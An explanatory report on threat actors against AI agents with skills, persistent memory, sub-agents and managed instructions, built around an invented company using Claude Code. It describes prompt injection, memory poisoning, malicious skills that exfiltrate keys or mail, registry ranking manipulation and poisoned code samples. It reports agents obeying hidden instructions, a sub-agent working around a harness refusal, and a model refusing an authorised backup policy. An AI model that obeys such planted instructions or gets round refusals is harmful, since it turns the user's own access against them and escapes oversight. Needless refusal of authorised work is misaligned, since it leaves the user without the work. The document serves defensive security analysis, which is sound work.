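# Threat actors against AI agents with skills, memory, sub-agents and managed instructions

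## The parts of the agent and who can write to each

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and enforces permissions. A simple agent takes instructions from its user. Current agents also load skills, which are installable folders of instructions and scripts, often written by people the user doesn't know. They keep notes between sessions, delegate parts of a job to other agents, and receive instructions that an employer sets for every agent on its machines.

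Skills, memory, sub-agents and managed instructions each let someone new influence what the agent does. A skill's author may be malicious, an outsider may get a false note into the agent's memory, a sub-agent may mislead the agent it reports to, and an employee or administrator may misuse their access. How much influence each of them gains depends on which files they can write to, when the model reads those files, and which actions the harness blocks regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents these details for Claude Code, its coding agent.

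### One task, followed through

Calder Freight is an invented company whose staff use Claude Code for programming and office work. The IT department installed it on every laptop, together with a page of company-wide instructions and a set of enforced rules. Ines, a developer on the billing team, has connected the agent to the team's code repository, the issue tracker and her mailbox. Her team wrote one skill, for preparing releases, and installed another, for reading PDF invoices, from a registry (a public site that lists or hosts skills). One morning she tells the agent that some customers received two invoices for March and asks it to find out why, fix the fault and draft replies to the people who complained.

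By then the agent's context window, the text the model works from at any moment, already holds a lot of text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated session with representative sizes, measured in tokens (chunks of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The harness's system prompt comes first, at 4,200 tokens, followed by 680 tokens of memory, 280 describing the machine and working directory, 120 listing connected tools and 450 of skill descriptions. The user's personal instruction file adds 320 and the project's adds 1,800. The simulated company has no managed instructions, which are text an organisation places in the context of all its agents; where they exist, they load before the user's and the project's files. The total is 7,850 tokens, none of which appears on the user's screen. The user's request is 45 tokens, about half a percent of what the model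 starts from.

The agent then matches Ines's request against the skill descriptions and loads the full text of the PDF skill to read the attached invoices. It opens emails and source files and receives the contents of each as a tool result. A single source file in Anthropic's simulation takes 2,400 tokens, more than fifty times as many as the request. Because the billing code is large, the agent becomes an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts. It starts a sub-agent to trace how the system generates invoices. The simulated sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files in its own context window and returns a 420-token report. After receiving the report, Ines's agent edits the code, runs the tests and drafts the replies. It may also save a note for future tasks, for instance that the finance team counts a re-sent invoice as a new document.

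When a session fills the context window, the harness compacts it by replacing the conversation with a summary. The harness then reloads the main instruction files and the memory index in full from disk. It also restores skills the agent has used, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. A customer's email remains only to the extent that the summary includes it, although Anthropic says the harness also re-reads up to five recently modified files that the agent had opened.

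### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Ines's request is an instruction. A customer's email is data, something for the agent to read and take into account without obeying it. The model receives both as parts of one sequence of text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step of an agent as a draw from a probability distribution:

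*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *aₜ* is the agent's next action, *f* is the language model, *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ is the agent's memory, which includes the system prompt. The action depends jointly on everything to the right of the bar, and nothing in the expression marks *p* as the only source of instructions.

Other software solved a similar problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels. A parameterised database query sends the query template separately from the values, so a customer's surname can never be executed as part of the query. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and argues that agent skills have no equivalent, because the skill author's directions and the material the skill works on are both natural language, which the model processes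 identically. The claim that the model processes them identically is slightly too strong, since a harness can label text by origin and training can teach a model to give the labels weight. But the labels are themselves text in the same sequence, and the model only tends to respect them, so they don't guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

To check an action properly, a defender would need to know which input led the model to take it and where that input came from. Siu and colleagues define functions that would return this information, and call them oracles because perfect versions may not exist in practice. A neural network doesn't record which input led to an action, so the defender has to infer this information from the network's workings.

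This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content the agent reads. Siu and colleagues count an injection as successful only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. They argue that some earlier definitions were too broad because they counted any instruction inside a data source as an attack. At Calder Freight, the second condition separates attacks from ordinary requests. A customer who writes "please send the corrected invoice to our accounts department" is an outsider giving an instruction, but Ines would probably want the agent to draft that reply. If the same email also told the agent to forward every other customer's invoices, and the agent complied, both conditions would be met. A filter that looks only for commands in emails would block both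 instructions.

The underlying weakness has an older name in computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it on their behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file and its users do not. A user names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Ines's agent is in a similar position, since it has access to her mailbox and repository and takes in text from people who do not. Injection is a way to get hostile instructions into an agent, while the deputy problem concerns the authority the agent uses to carry them out. An injection does little harm if the agent cannot send, spend or delete anything. An agent can also act as a confused deputy without any hidden instruction, for example by paying an invoice using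 a false account number from its own notes.

Siu and colleagues divide sources into authenticated ones, such as users and system processes, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and outside files. Skills, memory and sub-agents are hard to classify this way. For example, Ines installed the PDF skill, but a stranger wrote it. The agent wrote its own notes, but perhaps based them on something a customer told it.

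### Instruction files

Claude Code reads instructions from plain text files named CLAUDE.md. An organisation can place one on every machine, a user can keep a personal one, and a project can include one in its repository, where everyone on the team receives it. The harness loads the files from broadest to most specific and joins them end to end, so a later file does not override an earlier one. Anthropic warns that when two files conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. For example, if Calder Freight's managed file forbids pasting customer names into code comments and the billing project's file calls for them, the software has no rule for deciding which instruction applies.

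Anyone who can commit to the repository can write to the project's file. Subdirectories can have instruction files too. Anthropic's harness loads each of these only when the agent first works on a file in that directory, so instructions Ines has never seen can enter halfway through a task. An instruction file can also import other files, through up to four further links. The first time a project tries to import a file from outside the working directory, the harness shows the user a dialog listing the files, and the user can decline. In ordinary sessions, imports in the user's own file load without a dialog.

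All of this text, including the employer's, reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic says that the model tries to follow the text but that nothing guarantees strict compliance.

### Persistent memory

Persistent memory is text an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code's version, auto memory, is on by default in local sessions. The model writes the notes and decides what to keep, but Ines can also tell it to remember something. There are four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approvals the user has given, ongoing work, and pointers to outside information such as an issue tracker.

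The notes are text files on her laptop, with one folder per repository. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. Longer notes are in separate files that the agent opens when it judges them relevant. Claude Code periodically deletes old session transcripts but not the memory folder, so a note can long outlast the transcript of the conversation that produced it. The note stays until Ines or the agent edits or removes it.

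Ines can open and edit the files at any time, and the interface shows a brief message when the agent saves or recalls something. Any program running with her file permissions could also change them. Claude Code labels each structured note with its type and the time it was written, but neither label shows whether the fact came from Ines or from an email attachment. In the next session, facts from either source would appear in the same list, in the model's own words.

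### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that several dozen products have since adopted it, among them Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

Skills load in three stages. At the start, the model normally sees only each skill's name and description. When the user calls a skill by name, or the model judges from the description that it fits the task, the full text of SKILL.md enters the conversation. Reference files load later if the instructions point to them. The agent runs scripts and sees their output, but their source code normally stays out of the context window. Li and colleagues note that a skill's author writes both the description that gets it chosen and the instructions that follow,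 and that nothing checks that the two match.

An employer can deploy skills to every machine, a user can save them in a home folder, and a repository can include them. If skills from these three sources share a name, the employer's version takes precedence over the user's, and the user's over the repository's. Skills can also come from plugins (installable bundles of extensions) or from the user's online account, which a running session checks for changes about every ten minutes while someone is working.

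Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a field called allowed-tools, which lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn in which the skill runs. Despite the field's name, all other tools remain available under the normal rules. The permission ends with the user's next message, but the skill's text stays in the conversation. A skill in a repository can pre-approve tools this way even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted, and Anthropic advises people to review the field before running the agent there. An explicit rule to deny a tool, or to ask first, still overrides the field.

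Li and colleagues point out that the standard does not require a skill to declare every action it uses, or a harness to hold the skill to the actions it declares. The skill can therefore still use any other action available to the agent. A skill's actual access depends on the product. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents into other software, does not read allowed-tools, so the skill gets whatever tools the host application grants. On the Claude API, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the machine. In Claude Code, it can run with the user's full privileges, although optional isolation modes now exist.

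Sources differ on how much authority a loaded skill has. Li and colleagues hold that it has the authority of the system prompt, the level reserved for whoever operates the agent. Anthropic describes the skill's text as entering the conversation as a single message, which would give it less authority. The practical difference may be small, because nothing marks the text as untrusted and the agent loads it in order to follow it.

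### Sub-agents

A sub-agent receives part of a task from an orchestrator and reports back. In Claude Code, it normally starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it gets its own system prompt, a task message that the orchestrator writes, and in most cases the same instruction files as the main conversation. It does not see the earlier conversation, so the sub-agent tracing Ines's invoices sees only the orchestrator's account of her request. It does not see the main agent's memory either, though its definition can give it its own memory folder. Sub-agents can start further sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation.

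A sub-agent's tools and permissions are much less separate from the main conversation than its context is. Unless someone restricts it, it inherits most of the main conversation's tools and its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need the user's approval. If Ines has set her session to accept file edits automatically, the sub-agent runs in that mode too, even if its own definition specifies a stricter one. If a background sub-agent requests permission and she grants it for the whole session, that permission also covers the main conversation.

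The sub-agent returns only its final report to the main agent. Because the sub-agent may have read pages and files that nobody reviewed, the harness scans the report first. It neutralizes text that imitates the harness's own messages and adds a warning line when it finds certain patterns, such as a mention of permission settings. It doesn't remove anything or judge whether the content is malicious. The report then arrives under a header stating that any instructions or approvals inside it carry no authority from the user. This header is a label of the kind discussed above. The session's permission checks are a firmer protection, and they still apply to anything the report leads the main agent to attempt.

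### Text the model reads and rules the harness enforces

Instruction files, memory, skill text and reports make some actions more likely when the model reads them. Permission rules are enforced by the harness, regardless of what the model has concluded. When the model calls a tool, the harness checks the call against the rules and allows it, asks the user or refuses. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed points such as before each tool call, can block actions in the same way.

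An organisation can set such rules centrally. Claude Code applies these managed settings above the user's and the project's, with a few exceptions listed by Anthropic in which a stricter value from a lower level still counts. Managed settings can control which tools, commands, servers and network destinations the agent may reach. Administrators can deliver them from a web console, a device-management system or a file on disk. Calder Freight might write "do not send customer data outside the company" in its managed instructions, which the model will usually follow. It might also limit network access to an approved list of domains, so that a connection to any other address fails even if the model has concluded that Ines wants it.

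Whether a sentence is guidance does not depend on which file it is in. Claude Code lets administrators put managed instructions inside the managed settings file, and they are still guidance there. Ines cannot exclude only the company's instruction file, but if she starts a session with all instruction files turned off, the company's instructions do not load either.

Enforced rules also have gaps, because they match actions regardless of purpose. Anthropic points out that an agent whose web-fetching tool is blocked can still reach the web if it can run shell commands, since it can use ordinary download programs. Closing that gap requires a sandbox that restricts network access at the operating-system level. Unless the organisation has locked permission rules to its own, developers can also add entries to a managed list of permitted actions, though they cannot remove any. A rule that lets the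 agent send email permits both the reply Ines wanted and one prompted by a stranger's attachment.

| Part | Who may write to it | When the agent reads it | How long it lasts | Whose authority it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed instructions | Administrators | At session start, before other instruction files | Until an administrator changes them | The employer's, as guidance |
| User's instruction file | The user; programs with the user's file access | At session start | Until someone edits it | The user's, as guidance |
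| Project instruction files | Anyone who can commit to the repository | At session start; in subdirectories, when the agent works there | As long as they stay in the repository | The project team's, as guidance |
| Persistent memory | The model, drawing on anything it has read; the user; programs with the user's file access | Index at session start, longer notes on demand | Until the user or the agent deletes it | Nominally the user's |
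| Skill description | The skill's author | Normally at session start | While the skill is installed | That of whoever installed the skill |
| Skill text and reference files | The skill's author | When the user or the model invokes the skill | Rest of the session, partly surviving compaction | That of whoever installed the skill |
| Skill scripts | The skill's author | Normally never; the model sees their output | While the skill is installed | The user's system privileges, unless a sandbox limits them |
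| Tool results | Whoever wrote the email, page or file | When the tool returns | Until compaction | None |
| Task message to a sub-agent | The orchestrator | When the sub-agent starts | The sub-agent's run | The user's, at second hand |
| Sub-agent report | The sub-agent, drawing on anything it has read | When the sub-agent finishes | Until compaction | None, according to its header |
| Managed settings | Administrators | The harness applies them; the model need not read them | Until an administrator changes them | The employer's, enforced |

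## How the adversaries are classified

Malicious skill authors, memory poisoners, rogue sub-agents and insiders differ in what they control, the information they have about their target, their goals and how long their influence lasts.

### The four actors

A malicious skill author controls a skill's description, instructions and scripts, and can often change them by publishing an update. Someone who takes over an honest author's account has the same control. The author of Ines's PDF skill can learn from public documentation how Claude Code loads skills, but knows nothing about Calder Freight until the skill runs there. Since the author can't choose who installs the skill, the likely targets are things almost any victim has, such as passwords and access keys. The author's influence lasts as long as the skill stays installed, and longer if its scripts leave something on the machine.

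A memory poisoner tries to change an agent's later decisions by influencing what the agent saves to memory. The attacker usually can't open the memory folder, but controls some text the agent will read, such as an email or a shared document, and relies on the model to save part of it as a note. For instance, the note might contain a false bank account number that the agent will use when it next pays a supplier. The attacker normally can't see whether the agent saved the note or when it will use it. The note can affect decisions until someone corrects or deletes it.

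A rogue sub-agent works against the task its orchestrator gave it, or exceeds the authority that came with it. It controls its own report and can use every tool it inherited, but it receives the user's request only secondhand. Its goal may come from an outsider whose text it followed, from whoever wrote its definition, or from the model itself. Its influence normally ends when the main session does, unless it has changed files or stored a note.

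An insider misuses access that comes with a job. Ines can instruct her agent and edit the project's instruction file. An administrator at Calder Freight can write managed instructions and settings for every laptop, and some employees of the agent's vendor can change the harness or the model. Insiders know the most about the target, including which rules the harness enforces and often what the company logs. They may want customer data, money or revenge. Their changes last until somebody reverts them, which may be long after the insider has left.

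### What the new features add

All four have older counterparts in ordinary software.

| Actor | What they could already do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill author | Publish a package or plugin containing hostile code, which runs with the privileges of whoever installs it | Write hostile instructions in plain language, which the agent carries out with the user's other tools, such as a mailbox |
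| Memory poisoner | Hide instructions in a page or email and influence the session that reads it | Influence later sessions on unrelated tasks, even after the page or email has gone |
| Rogue sub-agent | As an ordinary program or outside service, return false data to the software that called it | Return a report that argues for a course of action, and use tools and permissions inherited from the main session |
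| Insider | Misuse their own account; as an administrator, install software on every machine | As an administrator, steer every agent with one sentence; as an ordinary employee, get the agent to use access they lack |

Administrators gain the least because they can already install spyware on every Calder Freight laptop, although a sentence in the managed instructions is quicker to write and easier to pass off as a mistake. An ordinary employee gains more because an agent can have wider access than its users. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a technique for collecting data through such an agent. A skill author can get past tools that look only for malicious code by writing the attack as instructions in English.

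### Published schemes

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, names five classes of adversary: an external attacker who prompts the agent directly, a malicious content provider, a supply-chain attacker, an insider or developer, and someone who has compromised a service the agent relies on. It treats other agents as a route of attack but not as a separate class of adversary. It considers insiders mostly as a source of unintentional weaknesses, but notes that one could deliberately plant instructions in a system prompt or switch off logging. The review also separates goals that cause harm, such as data theft and fraud, from "enablers" that help an attacker reach them. It counts persistence as an enabler, which fits memory poisoning well, since an attacker who plants a false account number in an agent's memory gains nothing until the agent makes a payment.

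*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position can be external, semi-trusted or in the supply chain. Knowledge is black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (the design but not the model's weights) or white-box (everything). The goal is to break confidentiality, integrity or availability. Persistence ranges from a single interaction to a sustained campaign.

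Two of these scales, knowledge and position, fit the four actors poorly. Almost anyone attacking Calder Freight starts with some grey-box knowledge, because Anthropic publishes so much about how Claude Code works. Insiders' advantage is that they know the company, which the knowledge scale doesn't measure. On the position scale, an administrator has far more power than the semi-trusted user with bounded access, and a rogue sub-agent has no obvious place. Chu covers both actors in a separate list of six: developers, operators, users, peer agents, supply-chain actors and the environment.

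The survey also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. The harm may come in the same model call, later in the session, in a future session through memory, or after a delay not tied to sessions. A skill that waits for a trigger fits the definition of the last class, but when sorting papers, Chu reserved that class for payloads in model weights or training data and for gradual drift with no payload. The survey's 116 papers fill 144 places in a grid of system layer against delay. Only nine of those places are in the two slowest classes for multi-agent coordination, the supply chain or governance. One person did all the sorting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but research on slow attacks in these areas is clearly thin.

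The list of adversaries in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) matches the four actors more closely. It has separate categories for malicious agents and for insiders with elevated authority, alongside malicious or compromised users, hostile content and compromised tools.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, sort attacks by causal mechanism, meaning the process that makes the attack work. They reviewed 98 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and identified 284 distinct attacks in eight classes:

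- 70 on tools, including those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services
- 57 by prompt injection
- 51 through skills and the software supply chain
- 34 on memory or the document stores an agent searches
- 24 on computer-use and coding agents
- 19 by backdoors that a trigger activates
- 18 between agents
- 11 on goals and planning

Each attack belongs to one class. An attack counts as memory poisoning only if it could not work without the stored text, and as a multi-agent attack only if interaction between agents is central to it.

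These totals count the attacks researchers have written about and don't measure how often each one happens. They also depend on how coders divide the material into separate attacks. Two coders recorded 280 and 251 attacks before reconciling their lists, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both. They chose the same class for about 79% of the shared entries that both had classified. The classes therefore seem fairly stable, but another team could easily reach a total far from 284.

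The four actors correspond only roughly to the categories in these schemes:

| Actor | Dehghantanha | Chu | Tallam | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill author | Supply-chain attacker | Supply-chain actor | Compromised connectors and tools | Skills and supply chain |
| Memory poisoner | Malicious content provider | Environment | Adversarial content sources | Memory and retrieval poisoning |
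| Rogue sub-agent | No class | Peer agent | Malicious agents | Multi-agent attacks |
| Insider | Insider or developer | Developer, operator or user | Insiders with elevated authority; malicious users | No class; attacker access is a separate field |

Practitioners more often use two other lists. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Most of the risks highlighted in its announcement are mechanisms, such as goal hijacking and tool misuse, but the tenth entry, rogue agents, is an actor (OWASP, 2025). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls such agents "autonomous insider threats". Like an employee, a sub-agent acts with permissions the company granted, but the comparison is weaker for deterrence because a sub-agent can't be threatened with dismissal.

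The July 2026 release of ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate purposes, such as initial access or persistence. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May release. Several techniques concern the features covered here. An attacker can change an agent's configuration files, which affects every agent that shares them. An attacker can also plant instructions in a shared conversation, such as a company chat channel, where one member's message can influence how the agent later responds to the others. MITRE also labels techniques by maturity. It rates the configuration attack as "demonstrated" and the theft of data through an agent's own tools as "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents.

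### Sorting by actor or by mechanism

If a line in the billing project's instruction file told the agent to skip security tests, it could have come from a colleague of Ines or from an outside contributor whose change nobody reviewed carefully. A scheme based on mechanism would put both cases in one class because the mechanism is identical. But Calder Freight would respond to them differently, by investigating the employee or by tightening its review of outside contributions.

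Sorting by actor also hides differences between attacks. A single skill author can attack through a script or through the text of SKILL.md, and Truong-Le and colleagues would count these as separate attacks even when they arrive in the same skill. The difference matters to a defender because a sandbox can contain the script but does little about text that leads the agent to misuse an email tool it is allowed to use.

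Mechanism labels can also be too coarse. Chu points to two real incidents that share a label in an earlier OWASP list: a mail connector that secretly copied messages to an outsider, and a project file that made GitHub Copilot run code. The first calls for a defense that checks components before installation, and the second for one that isolates what tools return. Chu proposes classifying attacks by the layer of the system they target, and offers a proof that a control reading only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof largely assumes its conclusion, because it takes the layers to have nothing in common. Real attacks often leave traces in several places. For instance, a false note that began as an email is visible in both a tool result and memory.

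Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, object to classifying threats along a single dimension, because an attack may enter at one point, alter something at a second and do its damage at a third. They label each threat by the part affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of system in which researchers have tested it. The labels don't record the order of events, so the attack's path can't be reconstructed from them.

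ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, records both named groups of attackers and the techniques they use. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 182 groups and, for company networks, 227 techniques in the October release. This record of groups exists because investigators have traced many intrusions to particular attackers. Much of the evidence on attacks against agents comes instead from experiments, in which researchers play the attacker and decide what access the attacker has.

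For skills, memory, sub-agents and managed instructions, the actor is a better starting point than the attack mechanism because a company can grant and revoke access. Calder Freight can decide whose skills to install and who may edit the managed instructions before it knows which technique an attacker will choose. It still needs to know how an attack works to judge whether a particular control would stop it.

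### Hard cases

Hidden text on a web page could lead the sub-agent tracing Ines's invoices to report that the billing code has no fault. Dehghantanha would call the attacker who wrote the page a malicious content provider. Tallam would also count the sub-agent as a malicious agent, a category that includes compromised ones. Both descriptions are right, since the first identifies who started the attack and the second identifies which part of the system carried it out. The sub-agent is often the more useful focus for a defender, because limiting its tools also reduces the harm the next malicious page can do, while blocking this page stops only one attacker.

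An outsider who steals an administrator account gains an insider's control but at first lacks an insider's knowledge. Tallam groups stolen credentials with malicious users and reserves the insider category for people whose authority is legitimate. In one method MITRE describes, the thief copies a browser cookie from someone who has already logged in, which may bypass multi-factor authentication. The thief can then change how the company's agents behave, and the harness receives valid settings from a valid administrator account. If adversaries are classified by control, this attacker belongs with the insiders, and requiring a second administrator to approve changes would hinder both. Other defences still depend on who is using the account. Vetting staff does nothing against a thief, and an alert about an unfamiliar device is unlikely to catch a real administrator using their usual computer.

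An agent can also cause damage when nobody is attacking, for example by deleting invoices that it wrongly takes for duplicates. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) includes this "benign failure" among five adversary capabilities, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors. Including it makes sense when designing limits, because a rule against deleting invoices works whatever the agent's reason. The case for excluding it is that only attackers look for ways around a control.

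That distinction is less clear for a capable agent. If the harness refuses an action, the agent may look for another route to the same result because it is trying to finish the job. An agent that accidentally deletes the wrong invoices isn't an adversary, but a sub-agent that works around a refusal has exceeded its authority and is rogue, even if no one set out to attack the company.

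## Malicious skill authors: how a skill turns an agent against its user

Suppose the author of Ines's PDF skill wants Calder Freight's access keys. The skill would still have to extract text from invoices, because people remove skills that don't work. For the theft to succeed, someone must find the skill in a registry, choose it over its rivals and install it. The agent must then load the skill for a later task and follow its hostile instructions, and the harness must permit the resulting actions. Criminals have already taken skills through all of these steps, but most of what is known about each step comes from laboratory studies.

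### Getting found and chosen

Registries commonly rank skills by converting the search query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing them. The skill's author controls one of the two texts. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested how much this helps an attacker, using 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They added about 20 tokens, chosen by an automated search, to the end of each SKILL.md and changed nothing else. With an embedding model from OpenAI, the altered copy scored higher than its original 86% of the time. When ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases, compared with about half for a typical skill in such a group.

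Popularity also counts. The researchers modelled ClawHub's ranking with this formula:

score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Downloads are counted on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 to 500 adds about as much as going from 500 to 5,000, and a popular skill's lead is smaller than its download count suggests. With an average number of downloads, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, altered skills won 94% of comparisons with newly listed skills at launch, but only 40% an hour later, once download counts had begun to diverge.

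Sometimes the agent chooses which skill to use. Saha and colleagues gave an agent pairs of skills that did the same thing. One description in each pair had an extra sentence, which might exaggerate the skill's abilities or say that it was trustworthy or actively maintained. Across four models, the agent picked the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. The experiment doesn't show how often such a sentence would lead an agent to pick a worse skill over a better one.

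A registry may review a skill before listing it. Researchers ran 94 skills, each with a plainly worded malicious instruction, through a local copy of ClawHub's review process. It flagged all of them but rated about a third only "suspicious", which would leave them available with a warning. When the researchers moved the instruction past the first 10,000 characters, where the reviewing model stopped reading, none of the skills received a blocking verdict.

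Li and colleagues describe attackers who, instead of competing for users, choose a name close to a popular skill's, buy or automate downloads and reviews, or take over an established account. Taking over an account is the most useful of these methods because existing users then receive the malicious version as a routine update.

### What installation permits

When Ines's team installed the PDF skill, they agreed to a tool that reads PDF files. Li and colleagues call the difference between what users think they are approving and what they actually approve the "consent gap". Installing a skill gives it access to every action available to the agent, including actions the skill doesn't declare. The PDF skill declares that it reads invoices and writes out their text, but the agent also has access to Ines's mailbox and the billing repository, so the skill does too.

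Approval of a skill carries over to every later session and usually survives changes to the skill, because it is tied to the skill's name, not to a particular version of its text. An author can therefore publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and add the hostile part later.

Cato CTRL, a security research team, demonstrated this attack with a skill advertised as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning ordinary output to the agent. The approval step would not have shown a user that the script downloaded a program.

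Permission rules and sandboxes can narrow *A*, but a skill doesn't have to state what it needs. An administrator who wants to set tight limits therefore has to work out the skill's needs by reading it or watching it run.

### Hostile code and hostile instructions

A hostile script bundled with a skill works much like malware in an ordinary software package. It can search the disk for keys and send them to the attacker, and only the script's printed output normally reaches the model. The hostile code may not be there when someone reviews the skill. A script may depend on an outside package without pinning its version, which lets the attacker replace the package later, or it may download its instructions each time it runs.

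An attack in the text of SKILL.md works by instructing the agent. For example, the author might tell the agent to forward the supplier's recent correspondence to an archive address after processing an invoice. The agent does this with Ines's own mail tool, so no hostile program runs. Attackers can also combine the two methods. *SkillJect* (2026) describes an automated attack that hides the harmful operation in a helper script and revises the skill's instructions until the agent runs the script.

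The text attack has no close counterpart in ordinary packages. The most similar attack is package documentation that includes a dangerous command for developers to paste in, but a person reads that command and decides whether to run it. With a skill, the agent does both, often while its user is doing something else.

Defences built for prompt injection are poorly suited to malicious skills. Many of them look for instructions in places that should contain only data, such as an email. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), the first paper on the subject, pointed out that this cannot work for a skill, which consists entirely of instructions. A defender has to find the bad instructions among the good ones, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell them apart. An instruction to "back up every edited file to our central server", for example,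 could be a sensible company policy or a way for the skill's author to steal the files, depending on who owns the server.

### How often agents obey: Skill-Inject

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this ambiguity. It adds 71 hostile instructions to 23 skills for jobs such as editing presentations and managing email. Thirty would be harmful anywhere, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to the attacker. The other 41, like the backup instruction, could be legitimate in some companies. Pairing the added instructions with ordinary tasks produced 202 test cases. Each agent ran in an isolated container, and a separate model judged from the command history, files and logs whether the agent had carried out the added instruction.

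The researchers tested the ambiguous additions with three versions of the agent's system prompt: one with a company policy authorising the action, one with a policy prohibiting it, and one with no policy. Carrying out the instruction is clearly a security failure only when a policy prohibits it.

The paper's main text reports success rates with no policy from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash, close to the headline figure of "up to 80%". Its appendix reports 8.6% and 67.6% for the same models in what appears to be the same condition. The two models rank the same way in both, but the exact rates are uncertain. According to the appendix, a written prohibition lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models, and the results then ranged from 2.9% to 56.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest.

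When the authorising policy approved the backup instruction and others like it, Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in only 1.4% of cases, less often than with no policy at all. In some runs it concluded that the policy itself was part of an attack. That caution would protect Calder Freight from a fake backup server but also stop the agent from using a real one.

The plainly harmful additions succeeded in 8.5% to 68.3% of single runs, depending on the model. Attackers can make more than one attempt by publishing several skills or trying different wording. Schmotz and colleagues also ran additions several times, varying the position, the skill and the task, and counted an addition as successful if it worked in any run. By this measure, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 62.2% to 83.3%. The two figures come from different subsets of the additions, so the increase is only approximate.

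An attack's success rate also depends on where the author puts it in the skill. Moving the harmful operation from the text into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without opening it first. Adding a supporting sentence to the skill's description, which the model reads at the start of every session, raised the average success rate across three models and all policies from 38.7% to 52.8%. A reviewer who reads only the main instructions would miss that sentence.

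### Harmful examples in the documentation

A skill's author can also attack without giving the agent a hostile order. Skills often contain sample code, which a coding agent adapts to the task and then runs. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the harmful operation inside such samples. For example, a function for reading PDFs might also send the computer's stored credentials to an outside address, with a comment calling this routine monitoring.

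The researchers wrote 81 hostile skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand them to 1,070, covering 15 kinds of attack. They tested every skill on eight combinations of model and harness, each time asking the agent to use the skill to process a file. A model classified each result by whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code without running it, or ran the code. Two experts checked a tenth of these judgements and largely agreed with them.

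The reported "bypass" rate, from 11.6% to 33.5%, includes harmful code that the agent wrote but never ran. The agent ran the code in 2.3% to 27.1% of trials. The paper contrasts its method with explicit commands, which succeeded 0% of the time under strong defences. That comparison comes from a single combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counts only commands that ran. Hidden examples on the same combination had a bypass rate of 13.5%, but the agent ran the code in only 2.3% of trials (25 of 1,070). The like-for-like difference is therefore 2.3% against 0%, which is real but much smaller than the bypass rates suggest.

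However, technical failures lower some of the rates. The lowest bypass rate, 11.6%, was for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, where 61% of trials ended in errors such as timeouts. Qu and colleagues counted these trials as failed attacks. Excluding them gives a rate of about 30%, although the trials that finished may not be typical.

One sample, a nine-line script, worked on all three models tested in Claude Code. It added a package source controlled by the attacker to the settings of Python's package installer. All three models treated this as routine setup, probably because companies often configure private package sources this way. The harm would come later, when someone installed a package and received the attacker's version. A sandbox that limits file access might not help, because the agent is allowed to write settings files inside the project. Codex produced similar files without breaking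 its sandbox's rules.

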